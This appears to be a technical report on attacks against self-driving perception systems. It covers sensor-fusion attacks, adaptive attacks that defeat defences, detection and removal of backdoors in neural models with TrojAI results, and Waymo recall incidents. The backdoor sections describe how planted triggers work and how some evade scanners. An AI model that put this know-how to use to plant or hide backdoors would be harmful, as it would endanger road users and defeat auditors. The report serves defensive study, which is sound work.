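Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into one estimate. Engineers have often regarded it as a defence because they assumed an attacker couldn't fool every sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could 3D-print a single object that camera-lidar fusion systems would fail to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and fusion algorithms. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) described attacks on camera-lidar models through the camera alone, even though lidar contributes more to the models' accuracy. More recently, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their repeating patterns on a model that fuses stereo cameras with lidar. They found existing defences ineffective and proposed a new one, which checks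 for errors in the similarity scores used to match the two camera images.

The most systematic measurements are for cameras and radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion models. The mildest vertical motion blur lowered the two object detectors' scores by 14% and 20%. At worst, it raised the average error of one depth-estimating model by 251%, while the errors of the other two rose by between 37% and 104%. The disturbances were blur and lens distortion, not perturbations designed for the models, so the results don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve.

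Disturbing the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered one detector's score only from 0.575 to 0.559. This small drop means that the radar had little influence on the result and could do little to correct a misled camera. The models had learned to depend mainly on the camera, which provides far denser data.

Fusion combines the sensors' data into one answer, using weights learned in training, whereas cross-checking compares the sensors' separate answers to detect disagreement. The earlier tests of OpenPilot, in which emergency braking helped when it had its own source of data, support cross-checking. Zhou and Wu's team recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and switching away from a badly degraded one, but they did not test such a system.

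### Attackers who know the defence

A car maker has to choose a defence before selling the car, and an attacker can then buy the car and study it for years. Testing the defence with attacks that predate it gives little evidence of whether it would stop such an attacker.

The difference can be stated exactly. Let $f$ be the undefended model and $g$ the whole system with its defence. An ordinary test uses the change that does the most damage to $f$, while an adaptive test uses the one that does the most damage to $g$:

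$$\delta_{\text{ordinary}}=\arg\max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \delta_{\text{adaptive}}=\arg\max_{\delta} L\big(g(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The adaptive change is defined as the permitted change that raises the loss of $g$ the most, so an ordinary test tends to make the defence look stronger than it is. In practice, even a good adaptive test can miss this change because the search for it is imperfect.

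A defence can catch far fewer attacks when they are designed to account for it. PercepGuard's developers reported that it caught 99.0% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow a target by camera, tested PercepGuard against an attack that took its check into account, and PercepGuard caught 2.8%. If both rates held in use, PercepGuard would raise an alarm less often during such attacks than when there was no attack.

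Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks best. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks substantially defeated many of the patch defences. SAC was easy to defeat, while PAD, which is very slow, resisted the attacks well. The adaptive attacks weakened NutNet, the best defence against ordinary attacks, more than they weakened DIFFender, which had one of the lowest scores in the ordinary tests.

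*AD²* does not test adaptive attackers, but argues that they would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for two of the paper's three attacks, but it does not apply to the ghost-object perturbations, which are digital.

Certified defences are proven to hold against any attack within a stated limit, including attacks designed to defeat them. They may still score poorly in ordinary comparisons. In one of Zheng's tests with a single patch, the certified defence ObjectSeeker scored 69 and NutNet scored 87. That test used an existing attack, which is where a proof is least useful. A fair comparison would be between the performance ObjectSeeker guarantees and NutNet's score under the strongest adaptive attack anyone can devise.

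### Eight hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 signs, each car passes 200 signs a day, and the fleet has 4,000 cars. The number of false alarms per day is

$$4{,}000 \times 200 \times \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} = 800.$$

Each car would have a false alarm about every five days. If one car a day met an altered sign, and the detector always caught it, 1 alarm in 801 would be genuine. At PercepGuard's reported false-alarm rate of 5.0%, the same fleet would have 40,000 false alarms a day.

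Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce the 800 to about one a day if their errors were independent. Errors are unlikely to be independent when the detectors share a camera, because low sun or a dirty lens can cause errors in both. The pair would also miss every attack that either detector missed.

### What the car should do after an alarm

If the car stopped in its lane at every alarm, this fleet would make 800 needless stops a day, some of them on fast roads with traffic behind. Anyone who could set off the alarm could also stop the car. Xiang and colleagues object similarly to defences that only raise an alert, because an attacker can force the model to keep abstaining and a fully driverless car has no human to take over. *AD²* suggests a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller, but leaves both to future work.

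Handing control to the driver works only if the driver has time to react. At 30 mph, a car travels about 34 m during the 2.5-second reaction time used in the lane-keeping studies, and it may have passed the sign before the driver acts. A driver who gets an unexplained warning every five days may also learn to ignore it.

A milder response is to give the doubtful reading less weight. The car can take more images as it gets closer, check the reading against the map and its other sensors, and choose the action that is least disruptive if the alarm is false. If it may have missed a stop sign, it can slow down early and prepare to stop, which delays it by a few seconds on a quiet street. If a speed limit seems to jump from 35 to 85 mph, it can keep to 35 until another source confirms the change. Sudden braking makes sense only when there is separate evidence of an obstacle.

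The fleet can also pool its alarms. If 50 of its cars pass each sign every day, the 800,000 daily sightings cover 16,000 signs. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a given sign sets off three or more in a day is about 1 in 53,000, so the operator would see such a cluster roughly once every three days and could send somebody to inspect the sign. In practice, false alarms would cluster more than that, because every car sees the same faded paint, but an inspector could deal with a faded sign too. Pooling would not protect the first car to reach an altered sign.

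## Finding and removing backdoors

An examiner looking for a backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor an example of the behaviour it causes. The methods available to the examiner depend mostly on their access to the system. A manufacturer may have the training data, the finished model and its earlier versions, while a car owner can only watch what the car does.

### What each method needs

Anyone who has the training data can screen it for signs of a backdoor. A common technique is to pass every training image through the trained network and compare how its neurons respond. If the images labelled "speed limit" fall into two separate groups, one group may be stop signs with a trigger and a false label. Abbasi and colleagues judge such screening effective against many attacks that combine false labels with a fixed patch. Screening is less useful against tampering that leaves the labels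 correct, as in Parsons and Li's lidar experiment, and useless if the attacker altered the finished model's parameters.

An examiner who has only the finished model can search for a trigger that would explain its behaviour. This search requires the model's parameters and usually a few ordinary images. The examiner can also compare the model's weights with those of other models, which requires no images but many similar models that the examiner already knows to be clean or backdoored.

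Some methods check inputs while the model is in use. One, STRIP, blends each incoming image with several others. Blending makes an ordinary stop sign hard to recognise, so the model's predictions vary, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same prediction. STRIP needs only the model's outputs. Such checks cause delays and false alarms, and triggers that differ from image to image can evade them.

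Removing a backdoor requires access to the model's parameters and some trusted data. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, since these may respond only to the trigger. Retraining adjusts the model on trusted examples.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

The central evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) The programme concentrated on examining finished models because, according to its web page, *TrojAI*, modern training sets are often too large and too public to secure.

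*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 19,264 models that the testers built, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds, research teams received training models labelled to show which had backdoors. They wrote detection software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no network connection. Keeping the test models from the teams prevented inspection by hand, because the programme's goal was automatic detection.

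Teams could submit new software about every 12 hours, so they might have learned about the hidden models from their repeated scores. To check for this, NIST kept a second set of hidden models in reserve. In a round from February 2021, detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, and about equally well on both hidden sets. They had overfitted to the training models, but there was no sign that teams had exploited the repeated scoring.

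Early rounds of NIST's backdoor detection challenge used models that classified invented traffic signs, which the testers had superimposed on road scenes. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 288 such models in the reserve set for the February 2021 round, half of them with backdoors. The testers used adversarial training on these models, partly to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from ordinary adversarial weaknesses. Some triggers worked on only one kind of sign or in only one part of the image, so a detector that searched only for triggers effective on every sign and in every position could miss them.

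### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, an early and influential method, looks for the smallest patch that makes a model give a particular answer. Let $m$ be a mask with values from 0 to 1, marking where the patch covers the image, and let $p$ be the patch's content. For each possible label $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\|m\|_1,$$

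where $\odot$ means multiplying the images value by value. The first term is low when patched images receive the label $t$, and the second penalises large patches. In an honest sign reader, a patch that turns every sign into "80" should have to cover a good part of the sign. If "80" needs a far smaller patch than any other label, the model may have a backdoor.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of labels. A model that reads 43 kinds of sign needs 43 searches, or 1,806 if the trigger might change only one kind into one other. K-Arm, a method from the programme, saves time by giving most of the computing to labels whose patches are small or shrinking fast. It also picks some labels at random, so that it doesn't miss those whose patches shrink slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods.

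Object detectors are harder still, because they consider many candidate boxes in every image. Several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one detector, in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, which Reese and colleagues describe as finishing in a few hundred seconds, narrows the search step by step:

1. It uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, such as a stop sign that becomes a speed limit sign.
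2. It places a trial patch near the first kind of object and briefly adjusts the patch to push all the detector's boxes towards the second class.
3. It keeps the boxes that respond most strongly, adjusts the patch for those, and repeats the selection.
4. It measures how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is, then decides whether the patch is a planted trigger.

ODSCAN searches only for patches that are simple polygons, because a trigger on a real object has to be a compact shape rather than a faint change across the whole scene. On 594 models from two rounds, it classified 94% correctly, while methods adapted from image classification averaged 61%.

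A trigger search produces a patch that anyone can test by applying it to new images. But the search can fail if the real trigger is large, varies between images or looks like ordinary scenery. Researchers in the programme also showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that resists this kind of search.

### Comparing weights across models

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a model's parameters could reveal a backdoor. They started with clean and backdoored models of the same design. If the models all began as copies of one published model, the researchers subtracted that model's weights, leaving only the changes from later training. They then rescaled each layer so that layers with large weights didn't dominate.

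A network may have tens of millions of weights, far too many to fit to a few hundred examples. Huster and colleagues therefore select the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If $z$ is the list of those 1,000 values, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

where the training models determine $w$ and $b$.

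Choosing the best weights from so many can produce false discoveries. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 48 models of each kind, an uninformative weight would typically have an AUC within about 0.06 of 0.5, but the best of ten million such weights would reach about 0.8 by chance if they were independent. Good results on the training models are therefore weak evidence and need to be confirmed on the sealed tests.

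Another difficulty is that two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. If they were trained from different random starting points, the thousandth weight in one does not correspond to the thousandth in the other. Sorting the weights within each block by value solves much of this problem. On networks that read German traffic signs, from a separate competition in 2022, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. Sorting made results worse when the models shared a starting point, because it discarded useful information about position. For one design in a TrojAI sign round, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.81.

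The method generally needs about 50 training models, each labelled as clean or backdoored. Someone who has bought a single model would have to train dozens of similar ones, half of them with backdoors, before testing it. The method would then give only a probability that the model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger.

### Scores by round, and what happened when conditions changed

The table gives AUC for the rounds on signs and objects.

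| Round | Task | Best trigger search | Linear weight method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| 2, August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| 3, December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | – |
| 4, February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
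| 13, February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. With 144 models of each kind, as in round 4, chance alone could move a score of 0.93 by about 0.03 either way.

The drop in round 13 is far too large to be chance. Huster and colleagues attribute it to test models whose data and triggers differed from those of the training models. Another weight-based method, using summary statistics, reached 0.75. Trigger search held up better, probably because it looks for the behaviour directly and depends less on whether a model resembles earlier examples.

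Weight analysis can still work when only the trigger is new. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version of their method on backdoors with one type of trigger and tested it on backdoors with another, getting an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0. The problem in round 13 may have been the combination of new triggers and new data, although the clothing models were also much simpler.

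The testers also ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. Several round 3 detectors worked on round 2 models, but none did well on round 4 models. One team's round 4 detectors failed on both earlier rounds, while another's did well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3. Detectors failed on other rounds even though all three used the same task, so a manufacturer should not assume that a detector that worked on last year's sign reader will work on this year's.

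In round 11, detectors were also more than 20% less accurate on backdoored models when none of the triggers was a colour filter over the whole image. This matters for road vehicles because an attacker would find it much easier to add a local object than to tint everything the camera sees. Detectors correctly classified only 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes, compared with 87% of the others.

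In round 3, the testers combined five detectors from three teams and got an error score of 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. Lower scores are better, and guessing gives 0.69. An auditor should therefore do better with several unrelated methods than with only one.

### Natural trojans and the verdict "clean"

A model can learn something much like a trigger from unbalanced data, as in the earlier example of stop signs next to a billboard. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them like planted triggers. The programme's testers prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

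To find possible natural trojans, the testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as backdoored. They found 7 among 50 clean models in round 1, 6 among 144 in round 4, and 8 among 72 in round 10, but only 1 among 108 in round 11. These are upper estimates of how often natural trojans caused such widespread false alarms, because detectors built on similar ideas can also wrongly flag the same model when it has no natural trojan.

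Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, is meant to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes. For signs showing 30 and 80, those features would mostly concern the first digit. If a recovered patch swaps those features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural, because a patch that looks like an 8 should make a 30 look like an 80. A patch that works through unrelated features is more suspicious. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one trigger-search tool by 17% to 41%.

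In object detectors, planted backdoors remain hard to distinguish from natural weaknesses. Patches can succeed more than half the time on detectors with no backdoor, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time, so a patch with a 60% success rate could indicate either one.

"Clean" can mean that an examiner found no sign of tampering, or that the examiner found no small patch that controls the model. A model with a natural trojan may be clean in the first sense and still be dangerous on the road. An audit should report the weakness whether or not anyone caused it, and address tampering separately.

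As with alarms about altered signs, most flags will be false if backdoors are rare. Half the models in TrojAI have backdoors. If only 1 in 1,000 purchased models has one, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag about 101 models in 1,000, and on average only about one of those would have a backdoor. A flagged model needs closer examination, preferably one that recovers a working trigger, before anyone accuses its supplier.

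### Removing what the search finds

TrojAI added removal to its aims in 2022. Its main measure, fidelity, rewards a method for stopping the attack and penalises it for damaging the model:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

$A$ is the attack success rate on images with the trigger, and $C$ is clean accuracy. For models without a backdoor, the first fraction is set to 1, so only the loss of clean accuracy affects the score. Reese and colleagues compare three methods from a 2024 round on image classifiers.

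| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the network's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The report also lists the last score as 0.97, but calculating it from the other figures in that row gives about 0.94 if half the models had backdoors.

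Simple pruning did the most damage to models without backdoors, which makes it a poor precaution. The correction method did much better, but it leaves the backdoor in the original weights and uses a second network to adjust the first one's signals as each image arrives. The second network had to learn from 288 example models and used 300 clean reference images. In a related test, replacing the reference images with ones from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

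Other methods change the model itself. SEAM, for example, retrains a model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again with a small set of correct examples. Ordinary retraining is less dependable. It weakened the backdoor in the BadNets sign detector but did not remove it. Language models look harder to repair, which matters for driving systems that use them. In the leaderboard table that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the highest fidelity for language models is 0.52.

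Some researchers conclude that completely removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. A manufacturer that has its own data and can identify the tampered examples is better off discarding the model and training a new one without those examples.

### How close the tests come to driving

The sign and object rounds are the best evidence here for driving models, but they cover only part of a driving system. None of TrojAI's rounds tested lane detection or a planner for road vehicles. The closest to a planner was a set of 240 models that steered a simulated wheeled robot around an obstacle, with the movement of nearby objects as the trigger. Detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on agents in two simpler navigation rounds, but those agents moved through small grid worlds that have little in common with a street.

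Models that contain many sub-networks may be harder to check. Georgia Tech reported that checking such a model for VillainNet, a backdoor planted in one small part of it, would take 66 times more computing power and time, which its researchers consider infeasible. Georgia Tech gives no baseline for the comparison. The figure cannot be for scanning each configuration separately, because a model with 10 quintillion configurations would need 10 quintillion scans. If the baseline were a five-minute scan, the check would take five and a half hours, and a manufacturer could easily run it before each release. With a 50-hour baseline, it would take about four and a half months.

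A manufacturer could also avoid much of the problem by limiting the car to a short list of configurations. Scanning 20 of them at five minutes each would take under two hours, but the car would lose some of the flexibility that makes these models attractive.

### What records of origin can add

An audit applies only to the exact model the auditor examined. A buyer can confirm that the model in the car is the one that passed by checking its cryptographic fingerprint. This is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file does. Fingerprints also help against an attack that Reese and colleagues consider, in which somebody downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result under a similar name. The altered copy would not match the original publisher's fingerprint. However, checking the fingerprint would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

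Records can also show who collected, labelled and changed each batch of training data. Once a search has found a trigger, these records can help a developer trace the tampered examples to a supplier and identify other models trained on the same batch, but they will not reveal the trigger itself. Records of changes to training code can similarly help trace tampering by insiders. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training with unauthorised code changes.

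Accurate records would not expose the street attack that Parsons and Li propose, because the company's own vehicle would make the recording. They also would not expose changes made after delivery, such as the backdoors Abbasi and colleagues describe, which an attacker activates by altering a model in a device's memory. A fingerprint check at the factory would miss these changes, so the car would have to repeat the check on the model it is running.

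### Who could perform which audit

The parties' access differs so much that the same audit would not suit them all. The table lists what each party could realistically do with the methods above.

| Party | Likely access | Practical audits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer that trains its own models | Data, code, parameters and earlier models | Data screening, trigger search, weight comparison, monitoring in use | Insiders who know the checks |
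| Buyer of a finished model | The model file, some trusted images and perhaps the supplier's records | Fingerprint and structure checks, trigger search, monitoring in use | Tampering in data it never sees |
| Regulator | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Inspection of records, independent trigger search, sealed tests of auditors | Limited time and expertise for each model |

A manufacturer is the only party likely to have enough similar models to search for backdoors by comparing their weights, and it can retrain a model if it finds a problem. It should assign the search to people who did not build the model, because an employee who planted a backdoor could deliberately avoid finding it.

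Access to the parameters may be the most valuable contract term for a car maker that buys a model. With the parameters, it can run the trigger searches described here and compare the network's structure with the published design, which should expose a backdoor built into the structure itself. Otherwise, it can only test inputs and outputs, and some backdoors provably defeat such tests. A private car owner lacks this access and depends on the other parties.

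A regulator would struggle to scan every version of every model, but it could test how well a manufacturer's auditors detect backdoors. Following TrojAI's example, it could give them a mix of clean and deliberately backdoored models of the manufacturer's design, without revealing which are which, and measure how many backdoors they find and how many clean models they wrongly flag. Each test would need new triggers and new data, because TrojAI's round 13 showed how badly a detector can perform when both change.

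## What has gone wrong on public roads

Failures on public roads can come from errors with no attacker, deliberate interference that needs no knowledge of the model, or adversarial or backdoor attacks. The recall reports, investigations and news reports described here include many cases of the first kind, dozens of the second and no confirmed case of the third. These sources all concern Waymo's driverless taxis, so they aren't evidence of how often other companies' cars fail.

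### Closed roads

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 taxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events that led to the recall. Waymo wrote the report and filed it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so the stated causes are Waymo's own account.

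In six of the events, all in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them. These are the clearest documented misreadings of signs among the recalls described here. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries.

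By 29 June, every affected car had new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more.

Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. California then barred the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It filed another recall on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events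 and was still working on a remedy.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before its view of the officer was briefly blocked. Claims Journal does not report whether anyone was hurt. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

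### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars were already programmed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

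On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi passed another stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove on, one of six vehicles to pass the bus during that stop. There was no crash.

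Most school-bus incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the November 2025 update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

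The query does not establish that the update failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the regulator's filing omits the total number of incidents as confidential.

### Where the fault lay

Other recalls followed rarer situations. In April 2026, an unoccupied taxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It had detected water that might be too deep to cross but slowed instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over this single event and, as an interim remedy, restricted where and when they could drive if flooding was likely.

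In December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing across a traffic lane, and then a second Waymo taxi hit the same truck (Tech Brew, *AV sector hits latest speed bump with Waymo incident in Phoenix*, 2024). The recall that followed concerned inaccurate predictions of how a towed vehicle would move (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with barriers such as gates and chains, a problem it had addressed with a software update in late 2024 (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars after collisions, says fix already in place*).

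Perception worked in several of these cases, and a later step went wrong.

| Case | Did the car detect the hazard or signal? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closure signs, Phoenix | No | The car drove past the signs |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area | Unclear | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | The car decided that it was in the bus's way |
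| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Partly, since it stopped and asked | A person gave the wrong answer |
| Floodwater, San Antonio | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Towed truck, Phoenix | Probably, since the recall blames prediction | The car misjudged how the truck would move |

A study that counts missed objects would not have revealed the faults with the school buses or the floodwater. Most laboratory attacks target perception, but this list gives only limited support to the idea that perception is the weakest part of a driverless taxi. Cars that rely more on a camera may fail differently.

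### What these errors share with attacks

The towed truck, the floodwater and the hidden police officer were all unusual inputs, like most adversarial examples. School buses are common, and the cars began mishandling them only after an update.

That fault looks much like a backdoor from the outside, because the cars drove normally until one particular kind of scene appeared and then did a specific wrong thing. Waymo describes it as an accidental side effect of a new prediction method, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. A school district could not have told an accidental fault from a backdoor using only its videos, but Waymo's engineers could, because they could check the software's history to see which release had introduced the behaviour.

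These failures most closely resemble adversarial attacks when a whole fleet shares the same fault. Each of the three recall reports lists the share of affected vehicles with the defect as 100%. Two cars running the same software are likely to misjudge the same towed truck one after the other, which would be a strange coincidence with two human drivers. Similarly, an altered sign that fools one car will probably fool others that use the same model. Repairs also go out to the whole fleet, and Waymo's school-bus update took 12 days to reach every affected car.

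Laboratory attacks often cause a model to give the wrong answer a high confidence score. It is harder to tell whether this happened on the road, because the filings don't include confidence scores. A car that drives at speed through a construction zone behaves as if its confidence is high, but the Austin taxi's confidence was low enough to trigger a request for help.

The main difference from an attack is that nobody chose these inputs for their effect on the model. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. That distance is a good test of how the cars handle situations that arise naturally, but a much poorer test of how they would handle a pattern optimised against them.

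Repairs do not always prevent later failures. The June update did not keep cars out of closed lanes in October. Similarly, a model trained to resist one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

### Cones in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November, one man had blocked its taxis with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). His motive is unknown. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that provides vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

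Waymo estimated its total losses at about $2,000. The district attorney's office initially said it did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. It later said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man. In early December, the police were still unsure whether they could charge him.

Tangermann explains that the taxis treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. The model therefore interprets the scene correctly, but the cone falsely indicates that the road is closed. Mobileye made a similar argument about projected road signs, saying that its device had read what was there. A cone that covers a camera would be sensor interference. Neither use of a cone is an adversarial perturbation, because neither exploits an error in a learned model.

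If Waymo's cars drove around cones more readily, they would be harder to trap but more likely to endanger road workers. In May, the cars gave cones too little weight and drove into an active construction site, while in Denver, one man used cones to delay them. A delayed taxi is usually the lesser harm, so there is a good case for accepting some of this interference and leaving the rest to the police.

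Other people have set driverless taxis on fire, slashed their tyres and covered them in graffiti. These acts require no knowledge of machine learning, and fire and slashed tyres do far more damage than the cones.

### No confirmed attack

Neither the three recall reports nor the NTSB's account of the January incident in Austin mentions an attacker, and the news reports do not describe anyone using an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor against a vehicle in ordinary service. These documents cover a single company, whose cars use detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. They cannot replace a search of incident databases, and they contain nothing about attacks on privately owned cars, lorries, trains, ships or aircraft.

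The attacks on commercial cars and cameras described earlier were demonstrations by researchers, and the backdoors were experiments.

### Rare or unrecognised

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that attacks are difficult and achieve little. Most of the published attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on recent cars had no effect. Hiding a permanent stop sign from a Waymo taxi would be harder still, because the taxi's map also records such signs. The man in Denver stopped dozens of taxis with equipment from a hardware shop, so a person with a similar aim has little reason to spend months optimising a pattern. His campaign shows that hostility towards driverless cars exists, so a lack of motive cannot be the whole explanation.

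The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. If a car drives past an altered stop sign on an empty street, there is no crash to investigate. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of press coverage, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the buses in Austin had cameras that filmed passing cars. A stop sign has no camera, and there is no school district to complain when a car ignores it. Even when somebody reports a failure, an investigator would reasonably assume it was an ordinary error, because those are much more common than attacks.

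How much an empty record proves depends on how often investigators would recognise an attack. If $N$ attacks have taken place and investigators recognise each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{none recognised})=(1-q)^N.$$

If the chance $q$ that an attack is recognised is 50%, five attacks would all go unrecognised only about 3% of the time, so a complete record with no attacks in it would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If $q$ is 5%, even 58 attacks would have a 5% chance of all going unrecognised. Nobody appears to have measured $q$. Researchers could estimate it by giving investigators the usual records from a mixture of staged attacks and ordinary failures and asking them to tell which were which. TrojAI tested backdoor detectors in a similar way.

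A taxi company is surely more likely than a private owner to recognize an attack. Waymo's safety committee met the day after seven cars entered the same kind of closed lane in one region. An altered sign on a busy taxi route would produce a similar cluster of failures at one place, giving the company a strong reason to inspect the sign. A private owner whose car misses a sign or briefly shows the wrong speed limit will probably take over and forget about it.

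Frequent attacks on driverless taxis therefore seem unlikely, although outsiders would know about them only if the company also published what it found. The record provides much less evidence about isolated attacks on taxis, and almost none about attacks on cars with driver assistance. It also can't rule out backdoors that nobody has triggered yet, because they would not have caused any failures.

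### What vehicle logs could reveal

The two school-bus faults looked the same from the street. Investigators could tell them apart because one set of records linked the behaviour to a software release, and another contained the question the taxi sent to Michigan and the answer it received. Similar records would help identify an attack.

Suppose a car has driven through a stop sign that has a sticker on it. An investigator with full logs could work through the driving system in order:

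1. The saved images show whether the camera recorded the sign clearly. If glare or dirt hid it, the cause lies with the sensor or the conditions.
2. The detector's output shows whether the car found the sign, and at what distance. If it did, the fault is in tracking, planning or control, as it was with the floodwater.
3. If the detector missed the sign, the investigator can run the saved images through the same software again, then repeat the test with the sticker digitally removed. If the sign is detected only in the second test, the sticker caused the error.
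4. Records from other cars show whether they failed at the same sign, and whether the failures began when the sticker appeared or when the software changed.

If the same sticker caused failures on many different signs, but only after a particular update, a backdoor would be a serious possibility. Investigators would next audit the model and its training records for backdoors.

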